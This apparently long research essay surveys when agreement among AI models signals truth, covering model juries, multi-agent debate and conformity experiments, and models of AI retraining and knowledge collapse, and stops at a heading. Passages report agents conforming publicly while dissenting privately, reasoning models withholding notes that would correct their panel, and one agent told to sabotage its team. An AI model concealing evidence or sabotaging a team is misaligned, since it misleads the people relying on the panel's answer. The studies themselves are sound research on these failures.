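When several models get the same question wrong, comparing their answers can still reveal an error if the answers differ. If four models try to work out a whole number and answer 12, 31, 31 and 207, anyone comparing the answers can see that at least two are wrong.

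Liu (2026), in *LLMs as a Jury*, used agreement between models to check answers. Four models from different companies each solved a problem without seeing the others' work, and the panel's answer was the most common one. Keeping the models separate matters because models that see each other's answers often change their own. Liu also used the models to choose among 12 attempts that one of them had made at each of 30 hard problems from a mathematics competition. A model that scored the attempts itself picked a correct one for 9 problems. Choosing an attempt that matched the panel's answer gave a correct one for 17 problems, which were all the problems that had a correct attempt.

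The models' errors were far from independent, with an average correlation of 0.47. The check worked because it depends on something else as well. In Liu's model the chance that a panel of *M* agrees on one wrong answer is

(chance that all *M* are wrong) × *s*^*M*

where *s* is the chance that a model in error gives the most tempting wrong answer. Suppose all four models are wrong on 10% of problems. If *s* is 0.3, they agree on the same wrong answer less than once in 1,000 problems. If *s* is 0.8, because there is one obvious mistake to make, they do so about 4% of the time.

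The four models never all gave the same wrong answer to a competition problem, but there were only 60 problems. They did so on 3% of graduate science questions and 14% of questions from MMLU-Pro, a general knowledge test. Many of the shared science errors came from a habit common to all four models, such as giving a quantity in the usual textbook unit when the question specified another. MMLU-Pro questions have at most ten options, so models could also pick the same wrong one by chance. The models got surprisingly few of the science and general knowledge questions right, so newer or better-prompted models might share fewer errors.

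### What agreement is worth on different questions

Someone who finds that every model agrees wants to know how likely they are to be right. The answer varies a lot by type of question:

| Type of question | Panel | How often unanimous answers were right |
|---|---|---|
| Standard mathematics problems | Liu, four models | 99.5% |
| Short computer programs | Liu, programs that behave identically | 95% |
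| Whether one sentence follows from another | Kohli, nine models | 91% |
| Graduate science, multiple choice | Liu, four models | 77% |
| General knowledge, multiple choice | Liu, four models | 70% |

Agreement between models is strong evidence when a problem has many possible wrong answers and each model has to work out its own answer, as in mathematics and much of programming. Disagreement on such problems is a good reason to have a person check the work, since the models' programs passed their final tests only 53% of the time when they behaved differently.

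When AI models agree on a forecast, their agreement mostly reflects the information available to them. If three models all give an event a 30% chance, that may be the best possible forecast, or all three may have missed the same news story, and a reader can't tell which from their agreement. Adding a model with access to different information would help more than adding another that reads the same pages.

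Whether the sealant is safe is among the questions on which agreement between models is the weakest evidence. Models mostly answer such questions from their training text, and many of those pages may trace back to one claim by the manufacturer. A yes-or-no question also has only one wrong answer, so models that get it wrong all agree. After one popular assistant answers that the sealant is safe, the same answer from two more should hardly reassure the contractor. If one of them disagrees, he has good reason to look further, but not yet to believe it. The five testers' result is better evidence than the answers of any number of assistants trained on the same web pages, because the testers heated the sealant in an oven.

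## What happens when one AI agent is right and the rest are wrong

When three AI models vote on the sealant and only one of them is right, the wrong answer wins. If the models talked before voting, the one with the right answer might persuade the others, or it might give in to them. Researchers test this with multi-agent debate, in which AI agents exchange answers over several rounds on questions with known answers.

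The agents in these experiments have no money, funders or careers, so they don't lose grants or get replaced by a more agreeable auditor when they disagree. If a correct minority still fails to correct the rest, such penalties can't be the reason.

### A debate about a spy

Wu, Li and Li (2025), in *Can LLM Agents Really Debate?*, used logic puzzles about knights, who always tell the truth, knaves, who always lie, and spies, who may do either. One puzzle has four players, and exactly one of them is a spy:

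- Rachel says that she and Violet have the same role.
- Violet says that Rachel is telling the truth.
- Olivia says that exactly one of Rachel and Violet is telling the truth.
- Peter says that exactly one of these is true: the number of knaves is even, or an odd number of the other three players are lying.

Rachel and Violet are knights, Olivia is a knave and Peter is the spy. Each agent first works out all the roles alone. The agents then discuss the players one at a time, and after each discussion every agent can change its answer about that player. At the end they vote.

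In an invented debate on this puzzle, Agent A starts with the right answer, while B and C say that Olivia is the spy and Peter is a knight. A can prove them wrong. If they were right, there would be no knaves, and zero is even, so Peter's first statement would be true. His second would also be true, because Olivia would be the only liar. But Peter claimed that exactly one of the two is true, and a knight can't say anything false.

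| Stage | Spy named by A, B and C if B follows the proof | Spy named by A, B and C if A gives in |
|---|---|---|
| Working alone | Peter, Olivia, Olivia | Peter, Olivia, Olivia |
| After the discussion | Peter, Peter, Olivia | Olivia, Olivia, Olivia |
| Vote | Peter, 2 to 1 | Olivia, 3 to 0 |

In the right-hand column, someone who saw only the vote would know that three agents agreed, but not that one had started with the right answer.

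### How often the right answer survives

Debate raised the share of four-player puzzles that the teams solved by vote from 17% to 69%. But agents in a wrong majority usually stayed with it. Gemini 2.5 Flash left in 34% of cases, GPT-5-mini in 30%, and the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite in less than 4%. Agents in a correct majority stayed with it more than 97% of the time.

Wu and colleagues found that the rare shifts away from a wrong majority improved a team's final accuracy more than any other kind of change. They also found that agents in a correct minority kept their answers more often than agents in a mistaken minority corrected theirs, so being outnumbered doesn't always make an agent give in.

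An AI agent with the right answer often gives it up when the majority is wrong. In *Group Perspective Matters* (2026), agents running a small model, Qwen3-8B, abandoned a correct minority answer for the majority's wrong one in 23% to 51% of cases in ordinary debates, depending on the test. Special training cut this to between 13% and 18%, and made agents in a mistaken minority more likely to accept a correct majority's answer.

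A correct minority can also hold out without persuading anyone. Hao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Flips Are Conformity*, controlled how many of an agent's four peers had the right answer, then checked where the agent ended up:

| Correct peers out of four | How often the agent finished with the right answer |
|---|---|
| 0 | 5.6% |
| 1 | 14.0% |
| 2 | 61.2% |
| 3 | 89.2% |

One correct peer made little difference against three mistaken ones.

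Wrong majorities may also be more persuasive than right ones. Qu, Fu and Hu (2026), in *Easier to Mislead Than to Correct*, showed four small models the answers of six scripted peers. When the peers disagreed among themselves, the models abandoned 16% of their correct answers, and when all six gave the same wrong answer, they abandoned 63%. Six correct peers had a weaker effect, raising the models' rate of correcting wrong answers from 33% to 52%. This is partly because the questions a model gets wrong tend to be harder, and because the peers gave no reasons that might have helped. The models varied widely, with Qwen2.5-7B abandoning 96% of its correct answers when faced with a unanimous wrong group and Gemma-2-9B abandoning 18%.

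### What an ally is worth

In the 1950s the psychologist Solomon Asch asked people to compare the lengths of lines after several others had all given the same wrong answer. The people he tested went along with the group about 32% of the time. When one other person gave the right answer, this fell to 5.5%.

Soffer, Shwartz-Ziv and Shani (2026), in *LLMs Trust Their Own*, ran a similar test on 12 AI models. Each model first answered alone, and only the questions it got right counted. It then saw the answers of seven scripted peers. The table shows how often the models switched to the wrong answer, by their number of parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model that roughly measure its size:

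| Correct peers out of seven | Up to 4 billion parameters | 7 to 14 billion | 27 billion or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 27.8% | 10.4% | 7.1% |
| 1 | 29.2% | 13.5% | 6.0% |
| 2 | 25.2% | 11.5% | 4.3% |
| 3 | 15.2% | 6.0% | 1.3% |
| 4 | 3.5% | 2.9% | 0.3% |

The large models gave in less to the mistaken peers with each correct peer added. The first correct peer didn't help the smaller models at all, and their errors fell sharply only as the correct peers came close to outnumbering the mistaken ones.

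Model size seems to matter mainly because larger models can solve more of the questions. A model that can solve 50 out of 100 questions and guesses the rest from four options gets about 62 right, and one in five of those is a lucky guess. If it can solve 90, only about one correct answer in 37 is lucky. It is sensible for an agent to drop a guess when seven others disagree, as reviewers do in an informational cascade. Consistent with this, Soffer and colleagues found that each model gave in most on the tasks it found hardest. Telling the models to reason before answering cut the average rate of giving in from 13.3% to 6.7%.

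The ally's identity also mattered. In some tests the prompt put the model in the same group as the mistaken majority and the one correct peer in another. This ally made things worse, raising the rate from 16.7% to 21.4% on average. When the majority were AI assistants and the ally was a human, the rate rose from 17.4% to 20.0%. The effect mostly disappeared when the models reasoned first. Still, a human overseer who joins a discussion among AI agents as one participant among many can't count on persuading them.

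### What an agent keeps after giving in

An agent that switches to the majority's answer may still hold the reasoning behind its old one. In *Silent Dissent*, Ni and Zou (2026) looked for that reasoning inside four models, using questions with an unstated middle step. For example, to name the capital of the country where the Sagrada Familia stands, a model has to identify the country as Spain and then recall that Spain's capital is Madrid. Three scripted peers then say that the answer is Rome. Ni and Zou examined whether a model that switches to Rome still represents Spain internally.

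To find out, they used the Jacobian lens, a tool that turns a model's internal state partway through its calculation into a ranked list of words the model is close to producing. They measured how often the original middle step appeared in the top 100 of more than 100,000 words, and subtracted the figure for an unrelated control. A score of 0 means the middle step appeared no more often than the control, and 1 is the highest possible score. They repeated the test with the agent's own earlier answer hidden from it.

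| Model | Agents that gave in | Their score | Gave in with earlier answer hidden | Their score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 8% | 0.85 | 89% | 0.43 |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 25% | 0.24 | 36% | 0.37 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 39% | 0.22 | 73% | 0.29 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 90% | 0.03 | 71% | 0.25 |

Many agents that gave in therefore still represented the step that led to their original answer, so a unanimous vote can overstate how much the agents agree internally. Most of this evidence comes from questions about birthplaces and universities, because few agents gave in about capital cities.

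This doesn't show that the agents still believed their first answer, because the hidden-answer test suggests that a model can work out the middle step again from the question, whatever it then says. Agents that gave in also represented the step behind the peers' answer, though less strongly. Ni and Zou artificially strengthened the representation of the original step to see whether it could still affect the answer. This brought back the original answer in up to 41% of trials with the smaller Qwen model, compared with 8% when they strengthened an unrelated step. The effect was weaker in the larger Qwen model and absent in the other two models.

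Reading these hidden representations also didn't produce better decisions. In all four models, when three copies debated freely, a vote based on their internal states after one round was slightly less accurate than a vote based on what they said. Hidden dissent may be a useful sign that agreement is shallow, but it doesn't show which agent is right.

### Changing an answer without any pressure

Agents also change their answers for reasons that have nothing to do with the group. Hao and colleagues took questions on which five copies of GPT-4o disagreed and had each copy answer again under three separate conditions: alone, with the other copies' answers, and with the other copies' answers and reasons.

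Agents changed 37% of their answers when they reconsidered on their own. Of the answers they kept, they switched 29% to a peer's answer after seeing what their peers had answered. Hao and colleagues count only these switches as conformity. Agents changed some other answers only when they also saw their peers' reasons, which is closer to persuasion.

| What changed the answer | Wrong to right | Right to wrong | Wrong to wrong |
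|---|---|---|---|
| Reconsidering alone | 727 | 452 | 744 |
| Seeing the peers' answers | 349 | 295 | 316 |
| Seeing the peers' reasons as well | 146 | 166 | 175 |

Yielding to peers corrected slightly more answers than it made wrong, while persuasion did slightly more harm than good. The teams' votes were 77.35% accurate whether agents debated with full reasons or reconsidered alone, but debate used 57% more text. Some of the improvement Wu and colleagues saw between the first and last votes may likewise have come from extra thinking rather than from the other agents.

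In *Most LLM Conformity Needs No Speaker*, Hu and Qu (2026) showed six small models a wrong answer six times without attributing it to anyone. The models abandoned 66.5% of their correct answers, compared with 10.3% when asked only to double-check. Attributing the same statements to six people lowered the figure to 57.4%, and attributing them to a panel of expert professors raised it to 79.4%. Most of what looks like peer pressure in conformity tests is probably a response to repeated text.

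Small shifts in confidence in one direction can also mislead a whole population, even one that starts out mostly sceptical. Dhayalkar (2026), in *Network Topology Does Not Matter*, measured how eight small models adjusted their stated confidence after hearing from one peer, then simulated 10,000 agents that followed the measured patterns. For four of the models, the population reached confident agreement on false claims, however the agents were connected. If average confidence in a false claim starts at 20% and rises by half a percentage point per round, everyone is certain of it after 160 rounds.

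### Staying silent and changing sides

An arbitrageur whose investors leave still knows that the price is wrong, but an agent that gives in may no longer have a different answer to offer, even if someone asks for it later. These experiments therefore don't test the limits to arbitrage that come from money, such as losing one's backing or being unable to profit from a correction. They are closer to the case in which overseers share the error. They also show that an overseer model can start with the right answer and lose it just by reading the others' answers, which more funding for the dissenter wouldn't prevent.

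Mansuri, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-agent discussion gains less when dissent is withheld*, model the difference between staying silent and changing sides. An agent that disagrees with the majority hides this with probability *c*, and if it does, it adopts the majority's answer as its own with probability *a*. Agents that speak up make others reconsider, and γ measures how much more often this corrects an agent than misleads it. A small correct minority grows if

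(1 − *c*)γ > *ca*

The left side is what the minority gains from open disagreement, and the right side is what it loses when silent members change sides. Rearranged, the condition is *c* < γ/(γ + *a*). If γ is 0.6 and half of the silent agents change sides, the minority grows as long as agents hide their disagreement less than 55% of the time. If only a fifth change sides, the limit rises to 75%. If none do, the minority can recover from any amount of silence short of total, so it matters whether an agent that gave in has kept its original answer.

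AI agents can disagree in private but conform in public. *Everyone Conforms, No One Believes* (2026) found this in populations built from eight models, with conformity rates between 64% and 94%.

Mansuri and colleagues tested their model with panels of five agents choosing between two job candidates. A shared briefing favoured the weaker candidate, and only the agents' private notes, taken together, showed that the other was stronger. In each round an agent made a public recommendation and could share one note, and the researchers separately asked for its private answer. As the model predicts, panels gained less from discussion the further their silence exceeded the limit. The same pattern appeared on two of three other benchmarks. Telling agents that a lone correct dissenter was worth more than agreement reduced their silence and improved the results.

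Panels that started with a wrong majority recovered more often than the model predicts. The model tracks only opinions, not evidence, and these panels typically recovered after someone had shared the decisive notes. This gives the sealant testers another reason to publish their measurements as well as their conclusion.

### Whether stronger models hold out

Most of these experiments used small or fairly old models. Soffer and colleagues' results suggest that larger models resist better, since their large models gave in to a unanimous group only 7.1% of the time, and 2.6% when they reasoned first. But in Ni and Zou's main test, the 27-billion-parameter Qwen model gave in more often than the 4-billion-parameter one. Hu and Qu also found that larger Qwen models were easier to mislead, although their largest had only 7 billion parameters.

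The panels that chose between job candidates included newer models, such as GPT-5.6 Luna and Gemini 3.8 Flash. The models that reasoned before answering hid their disagreement less, but their private answers moved to the majority's side more often. They also tended to share notes that supported their own choice and withhold those that would have corrected the panel. Switching off their reasoning made discussion more useful. This seems to conflict with the finding that reasoning halves conformity, but the results probably differ because the models in that test had all the information they needed, while each panel member had only part of the evidence.

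*Multi-Agent Teams Hold Experts Back* (Pappu, El and colleagues, 2026) gives the best evidence on models that were at the frontier until recently. Teams of four, built from models including Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5, discussed difficult questions for four rounds before voting. The teams scored between 6.3% and 41.1% below their best member. (If the best member scores 80%, a 10% shortfall means the team scores 72%.) They fell short even when the researchers told them which member had the most expertise on the question. Members tended to look for a compromise between the expert's view and everyone else's, and larger teams did worse.

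Scale reduces the problem on questions that a model can solve reliably, but there is no sign yet that it removes the problem on harder ones. If every popular assistant makes the same error, the question is likely to be hard for them. Scale may therefore help least with these shared errors, which are the ones a correct minority is most needed to catch.

Compromising can also protect a team from sabotage. When Pappu and colleagues told one agent to sabotage its team, the team's results hardly suffered, because the others diluted the saboteur's answers just as they diluted the expert's. Training agents to give more weight to a lone dissenter would help an expert, but it would also help a saboteur unless the team could tell the two apart.

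## When AI answers become evidence for later AI answers

The agents in these debates worked on questions with an answer key, so the researchers could always see which agent was right. Traders also find out eventually, because bonds mature on a fixed date and companies have to report their earnings. Contractors have no answer key for the sealant, and while they wait for one, they repeat the assistants' answer in manuals, forum posts and training courses, which AI companies use to train new assistants.

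### How soon the truth comes out

Questions differ a lot in how soon a settlement event comes and in how many people hear about it:

| Question | What settles it | How soon | Who finds out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does this program run? | Running it | Seconds | The person who ran it |
| Is this proof valid? | A proof-checking program | Usually minutes | Anyone who runs the checker |
| Will this bill pass by June? | The vote, or the end of June | Months | Everyone who follows the news |
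| Does this sealant survive heat? | An oven test, or a fire | An afternoon, or many years | The testers, or the public |
| Does this remedy help? | A large trial | Years | Mostly specialists |
| Why did this empire fall? | Perhaps a new discovery | No date | Mostly historians |
| Is this tax fair? | Nothing | Never | Nobody |

Code is the most similar case to the bond, although a program that runs smoothly may still expose its users' passwords for years. Also, ten thousand programmers can each discover the same mistake in an assistant's code through a crash and fix it without telling anyone.

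Forecasts can be checked on a public date, but a single outcome is weak evidence about whether a probability was right. If a model keeps giving a 70% chance to events that happen 60% of the time, it takes well over 100 outcomes to show the error. Metaculus scores its forecasters on many questions, which may partly explain why Spiro detected no AI influence on their forecasts.

Bad medical advice is harder to notice, because patients often recover whatever they do. Suppose 70% of people with a sore back recover within a month if they do nothing, but only 60% recover if they follow an assistant's advice. Most people who follow the advice will still recover, and may well be grateful for it. A trial would need about 350 people in each group to have a good chance of detecting the harm.

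Some historical questions have a true answer that nobody will ever confirm. Other questions, such as whether a tax is fair, depend partly on values, and people who disagree with the assistants about them may be in the minority without being correct. If every assistant leans the same way on such a question, that may be a good reason to want more variety, but no overseer can correct it with a measurement.

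### An AI trained on what people already believe

Beliefs can drift a long way before a settlement event comes. Acemoglu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *How AI Aggregation Affects Knowledge*, model people who learn from each other and from an AI that is itself learning from them. Each person starts with some evidence of her own. After that she gets no new evidence, and just keeps averaging what other people believe with what the AI tells her:

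*p*ᵢ(*t* + 1) = (1 − βᵢ) × Σⱼ *T*ᵢⱼ*p*ⱼ(*t*) + βᵢ*a*(*t*)

*a*(*t* + 1) = ρ*a*(*t*) + (1 − ρ) × Σᵢ αᵢ*p*ᵢ(*t*)

In the first equation, *p*ᵢ is person *i*'s belief, *T*ᵢⱼ is how much she listens to person *j*, *a* is the AI's answer and βᵢ is how much she relies on it. In the second, αᵢ is the weight of her beliefs in the AI's training data, and ρ is how much of its past output the AI keeps at each update, so a low ρ means fast retraining. In the first round, people listen only to each other, and the AI trains on their original beliefs.

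In the sealant example, 1 represents the truth that the seal fails and 0 the belief that it is safe. At the start, 20% of people are at 1 and the rest are at 0, and everyone listens to everyone equally. The minority writes little online, so its beliefs get 5% of the training weight. People's reliance on the AI is 0.3, and the AI keeps 0.7 of its past output.

| Round | What people believe | What the AI answers |
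|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.200 | 0.050 |
| 2 | 0.155 | 0.095 |
| 3 | 0.137 | 0.113 |
| 4 | 0.130 | 0.120 |
| Eventually | 0.125 | 0.125 |

Without the AI, everyone would have settled on 0.2. The loss comes entirely from the training weights. If the minority's beliefs had carried 20% of the weight, the AI would have started at 0.2 and nobody would have moved.

Fast retraining helps in this example, because the AI replaces its lopsided first answer sooner. If the AI kept only 0.1 of its past output, the final belief would be 0.1625.

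### What fast retraining does

The result about speed also requires that people listen mostly to their own group. This reduces a minority's influence even without AI. If a minority is 20% of the population and people are five times as likely to be linked to someone in their own group as to someone outside it, the minority's evidence has just under 10% of the influence on what everyone ends up believing.

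A company could make up for this by giving the minority extra weight when training the AI. The right amount depends on how separate the groups are and how much each relies on the AI, and the company is unlikely to know either precisely. Acemoglu and colleagues prove that if retraining is faster than a certain threshold, essentially no single choice of weights improves beliefs across a whole range of these conditions. The threshold is a ρ of at least 0.5, so an AI that keeps less than half of its past output at each update always retrains too fast. A fast AI closely follows current beliefs, which already give the majority too much influence, and feeds them back to everyone. A slower one keeps more of what people believed earlier.

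This test is demanding because the weights have to work for almost any level of reliance on the AI. With an 80/20 split, the range of conditions the theorem assumes also extends to people being more than 80 times as likely to have a link within their own group as outside it. An appendix shows that when a company does know the conditions, some weights improve beliefs however fast it retrains the AI. Fast retraining therefore makes good weights hard to choose safely, but it doesn't always make people more wrong.

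Two other results apply when both groups rely on the AI equally. If the majority's weight is above a certain limit, the AI always makes beliefs worse, and it does more damage the more separate the groups are. With an 80/20 split the limit is about 94%, so the 95% in the sealant example is just over it. Giving most of the weight to the minority isn't a safe remedy either. When people rely on the AI only a little, this weighting helps if the groups are moderately separate, but overcorrects if they mix freely or hardly mix at all.

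All these results measure error as the distance from the average of everyone's original evidence. That makes sense if people's mistakes are independent and cancel out. But the contractors mostly share one mistake, so people in the sealant example would have zero measured error if they ended up at 0.2. The testers need them to end up at 1, and an AI that gave everyone a fair share of influence wouldn't achieve that.

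### Why local systems do better

The paper's analysis of local systems fits the testers better because it assumes that only one group has evidence on each topic and measures everyone's beliefs against that evidence. For example, heating engineers might know about flues and farmers about soil. A local AI for flues trains only on the engineers, who also rely on it more than the farmers do. A local AI for soil has the same relationship with the farmers. Acemoglu and colleagues prove that these two systems improve beliefs on both topics compared with having no AI.

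If one AI with a single set of training weights replaces the local systems, beliefs get worse on at least one topic. Giving the engineers more weight in the single AI reduces the error about flues by exactly as much as it increases the error about soil, so the two errors always add up to 1. With the local systems, they add up to less than 1.

A real assistant probably isn't this inflexible, since its developers can favour medical journals for medical questions and building standards for questions about boilers. Knowing who is informed is harder. In the earlier example, an AI trained only on the 20% who know the truth would bring the final belief to 0.6 instead of 0.125. But if the 20% were mistaken, the same design would pull everyone from 0.8 to 0.4. A local system for the building trade wouldn't help the testers much either, because most of the trade believes the sealant is safe.

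### When fewer people find things out for themselves

Two of the same economists have a second model, about the supply of people who might notice an error. *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse* (Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar, 2026) assumes that a good decision needs both general knowledge, such as how sealants behave in heat, and knowledge of the particular case, such as the layout of one flue. People often acquire both at once. An engineer who works out why a customer's flue leaks can fix it, and she also learns something about sealants that other engineers could use. She is paid for the repair, not for what she learns about sealants, so an AI that tells her how to fix the flue removes most of her reason to investigate.

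General knowledge also goes out of date as products and conditions change. The model measures it by its precision, *X*, which is 1 divided by the variance of what people believe:

1/*X*(next period) = 1/(*X* + what people learn) + Σ²

where Σ² is the uncertainty that change adds in each period. Suppose *X* is 2, people learn 2 per period and Σ² is 0.25. Then 1/4 + 0.25 = 0.5, so *X* stays at 2. If AI advice halves what people learn, *X* falls to 1.71 in the next period and eventually to 1.56.

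The decline in general knowledge may reinforce itself. Knowing the layout of a flue is less useful to someone who doesn't understand sealants, so as general knowledge declines, people have even less reason to investigate. Whether this ends in collapse depends on the elasticity of effort, which is how strongly effort responds to its reward. Below an elasticity of 4, better AI reduces general knowledge but doesn't set off a collapse. Above 4, where a 10% fall in the reward for learning cuts effort by more than a third, a society that starts with too little knowledge loses the rest, and a sufficiently accurate AI causes a collapse wherever the society starts.

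In both cases, more accurate AI makes people better off up to a point and worse off beyond it. The paper proposes suspending personalised AI advice until general knowledge recovers, then permanently capping the accuracy of that advice. Better ways of pooling what people learn help at every level of AI accuracy.

In the model, the AI's advice is right on average and public knowledge becomes sparse but not false, so there is no mistaken consensus. The model is still relevant to a correct minority, because such a minority usually begins with someone who checked. If nobody takes a failed seal apart to see what went wrong, there may never be five people who know that the assistants are mistaken.

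### Objections to the collapse model

Kallel and El Louadi (2026), in *The tragedy of the cognitive commons*, accept that AI may weaken people's reasons to add to shared knowledge, but doubt that this leads to collapse. They point out that the outcome depends on the elasticity of effort, which nobody has measured. It probably varies a lot, since doctors and engineers, for example, have to keep learning to keep their licences and avoid lawsuits. The Stone Center, the MIT centre that released the model, likewise expects AI to erode knowledge without eliminating it in professions with mandatory training, according to its summary *Will AI lead to the collapse of collective knowledge?* (2026).

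They also object to the assumption that AI adds nothing to general knowledge. AlphaFold's protein structure predictions are available to every biologist, and AI systems now contribute to mathematics and weather prediction. The original paper partly addresses this in an extension where AI makes discoveries. General knowledge then never falls to zero, though it still declines as personalised advice gets more accurate. But the extension assumes that the amount AI discovers is fixed. If the same progress that improves AI's advice also increases its discoveries, general knowledge could grow.

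Acemoglu and colleagues expect genuine AI discoveries mainly where a computer can check the result, as in games, algorithms and formal proofs. Where checking is slow or expensive, they think AI-generated text is more likely to recycle existing information. If they are right, AI will add most to knowledge about the questions at the top of the table above and least to knowledge about those lower down, such as the one about the sealant.

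The other three objections are that AI may create kinds of knowledge the model has no category for, that people have raised similar alarms since Socrates warned that writing would weaken memory, and that no company will willingly make its product less accurate. The last objection is a serious problem for the proposed cap, but not a reason to doubt the danger. Robbins adds in *Your LLM needs a grandmother* that the generations in the model never overlap, so nobody older is around to teach the young.

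Some evidence fits the first steps of the model. Kallel and El Louadi cite a study of Stack Overflow, a public website where programmers answer each other's questions. In the six months after ChatGPT launched, the number of questions fell by about a quarter relative to comparable sites. The programmers may have moved their questions to private chats, where they could be learning as much as before. But when one of them discovers in a private chat that an assistant is wrong, the others don't see it.

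Nettasinghe and Zhao (2026), in *Dynamics of Human-AI Collective Knowledge on the Web*, fitted a different model to Wikipedia and found that after ChatGPT's launch, AI-written additions rose while human contributions fell. This makes it more likely that an AI trained on Wikipedia is partly learning from text written by earlier AI, though it doesn't show that Wikipedia became less accurate.

### Corrections that fail to spread

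An event that settles a question may still change very little if people keep repeating the old answer. Scientific retractions are a good test of this because journals withdraw papers publicly, and anyone can then count who still cites them.

In 2008 a journal retracted a trial of omega-3 supplements for people with chronic lung disease, after an investigation confirmed that the data were false. Lab Manager reports that Jodi Schneider's team at the University of Illinois found the trial was still being cited 11 years later, and had more citations after the retraction than before. Jason Hu, who works on research integrity at the publisher Taylor & Francis, wrote in an August 2026 essay that more than 100 papers, reviews, textbooks and similar works cited the trial favourably, and almost none mentioned the retraction. Thousands of other articles cited those works.

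The omega-3 trial is an extreme case, but studies of larger groups of papers are also discouraging. Candal-Pedreira, Ruano-Ravina and colleagues (2020), in *Does retraction after misconduct have an impact on citations?*, found no long-term link between retraction and citation counts. Papers in leading journals lost citations at first but later regained some. Only papers that were already highly cited showed a significant fall. In a study of problematic trials described in *The Scientist*, citations followed much the same course whether or not the journal had published a warning. The researchers weren't surprised, because the warnings came years late, when the trials were probably already part of the literature.

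Citation counts can mislead, because some people cite a paper to criticise it. Suelzer, Deal and colleagues (2019), in *Assessment of Citations of the Retracted Article by Wakefield et al*, examined 1,153 works that cited the fraudulent 1998 paper linking a vaccine to autism. Most were critical of it, although many published after its 2010 retraction didn't mention the retraction. Almost everyone in medicine had heard about that fraud. A correction to an answer about flue sealant would get far less attention, so it would probably fare more like the omega-3 retraction.

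### Credibility by repetition

Hu argues that AI makes this worse and calls the result synthetic consensus, in which a claim seems credible mainly because so many sources repeat it. The claim enters papers, textbooks, databases and AI systems without anyone checking the evidence again, and each new use makes it look better established. Hu also blames paper mills, which produce fake or worthless research for sale and add thousands of suspect articles to the literature every year.

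Hu's historical example shows that all of this can happen without AI. In 1865 the chemist Justus von Liebig launched a meat extract while promoting his theory that protein fuels muscles, which he had never rigorously tested. The same year, two scientists climbed a Swiss mountain on a protein-free diet and found that fats and carbohydrates had powered the climb. Although this minority was correct and had a good experiment, Liebig's ideas still shaped research and diets for decades.

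The essay argues about what AI adds to the problem but doesn't measure it. Nearly all of the omega-3 citations date from before ChatGPT, so they show how people handle retractions. AI could conceivably do better, since a program can check every paper it cites against a retraction database in seconds, which few human authors bother to do. Hu complains that most AI systems don't use these databases. He is involved in two projects that aim to change this, which gives him both relevant experience and a stake in the problem.

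Repetition can affect an AI's answers through its training data or through the pages it retrieves when someone asks a question. Suppose an assistant searches for the sealant and finds nine pages that describe it as safe and one that gives the testers' measurements. If the nine all trace back to the manufacturer's leaflet, some through an earlier assistant's answer, the ten pages have only two original sources, and only one of those mentions an oven. An assistant that goes by the number of pages will still answer that the sealant is safe.

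There is some reason to expect this, since Hu and Qu found that repeating a wrong statement sways small models even with no source attached. They tested repeated text in a prompt, which is similar to a set of search results but not the same. Newer assistants may be better at noticing that several pages share an origin, especially when the pages cite it, but they can't do much when every page has dropped the reference.

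### Correcting every user at once

A journal can't edit the papers that cite a retracted trial, whereas an AI company can correct its own assistant for every user at once. The equations from the first model show how powerful this could be. Suppose everyone has settled on 0.125 in the sealant example and the company then sets the AI's answer to 1:

| What the company does next | Where beliefs end up |
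|---|---|
| Goes back to retraining on what people believe | 0.56 |
| Holds the answer at 1 | 1 |

If the company holds the answer at 1, average belief passes 0.97 within ten rounds, even though people never rely on the AI for more than 30% of what they believe. If it makes the correction once and returns to normal retraining, about half the benefit disappears, because the AI relearns the old mistake from the people it taught. A correction therefore has to be protected from the company's own future training data. For example, the company could keep the sealant question in a permanent set of tests that every new version of the assistant has to pass.

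The example assumes a single AI. Other companies' assistants would keep giving the old answer until those companies corrected it too. Older models that people have downloaded would also keep giving it. The manuals and forum posts would stay online for the next round of training. A company that held the answer at 0 by mistake would bring everyone to 0 just as quickly, including the people who had started with the truth.

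## Recognising a correct minority and helping it prevail

An AI company has to decide whom to believe before it changes an answer for every user at once. Most people who dispute a widely accepted answer are mistaken. For every group like the five testers, there may be several that used a faulty oven or sell a rival sealant, and whatever helps dissenters in general will help those groups too.

Suppose 100 groups each dispute a popular answer and 10 of them are right. A programme that doubles every group's chance of persuading others, from 5% to 10%, adds on average half a correction and 4.5 new errors. The programme is worth having only if a correction does more than nine times as much good as an error does harm, or if someone can help the correct groups more than the others.

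Recent AI forecasts show that a minority isn't necessarily right because it resists popular enthusiasm. People who call AI overhyped often see themselves as a level-headed minority resisting the industry's hype. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) scored 18 months of forecasts and found that most had been too slow. For example, more than 1,000 AI researchers surveyed in December 2024 gave a median estimate of about 2054 for when AI would solve an open problem as hard as the Millennium Prize problems in mathematics. In September 2026 OpenAI published an AI's solution to one of the Millennium problems, and by October AI had solved hundreds of other important open problems. A funder who backed the sceptics in early 2025 because they were resisting the hype would mostly have backed mistaken forecasts.

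But the sceptics weren't a minority among forecasters. Expecting slow progress was the usual view, and the few who expected fast progress came closer to the truth. The former Google chief Eric Schmidt was one of the few to predict AI's success in mathematics, and the AI critic Gary Marcus called his forecast "pure fantasy". Company leaders were too optimistic, but only slightly. So the same sceptic could feel outnumbered by the industry while agreeing with most forecasters, and neither fact was any guide to whether she was right. (Most forecasters were right about the economy, where they expected no large effects on output or jobs by now.)

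### What a track record is worth

One way to judge dissenters is by how often they have been right before, but skill in one field may not carry over to another. In Todd's results, the worst misses on AI came from the general public and from superforecasters, who have the best records at predicting geopolitical events.

*Measuring Judgment Quality in Natural-Language Explanations* (2026) found another limit, using data from several seasons of forecasting tournaments. A forecaster's accuracy in one season correlated at about 0.7 with her accuracy in a later season, but at only about 0.13 with the accuracy of any single forecast she made. Squaring these correlations shows that a track record accounts for about half of the variation in later-season accuracy, but less than 2% of the variation in the accuracy of single forecasts.

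A foundation choosing whom to support for five years should therefore look closely at past accuracy. A contractor checking whether the testers are right about this one sealant learns very little from their past accuracy and would do better to look at their measurements.

Choosing people by their record can still work better than asking everybody. In the tournament reported in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026), a team of the ten best AI forecasters finished 0.26 points per question behind a team of professionals, which is effectively a tie. A team of all 274 AI forecasters finished 12.08 points behind. But people can only build a record on questions that get settled, so this method is least useful where a correct minority has the most trouble.

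### The surprisingly popular answer

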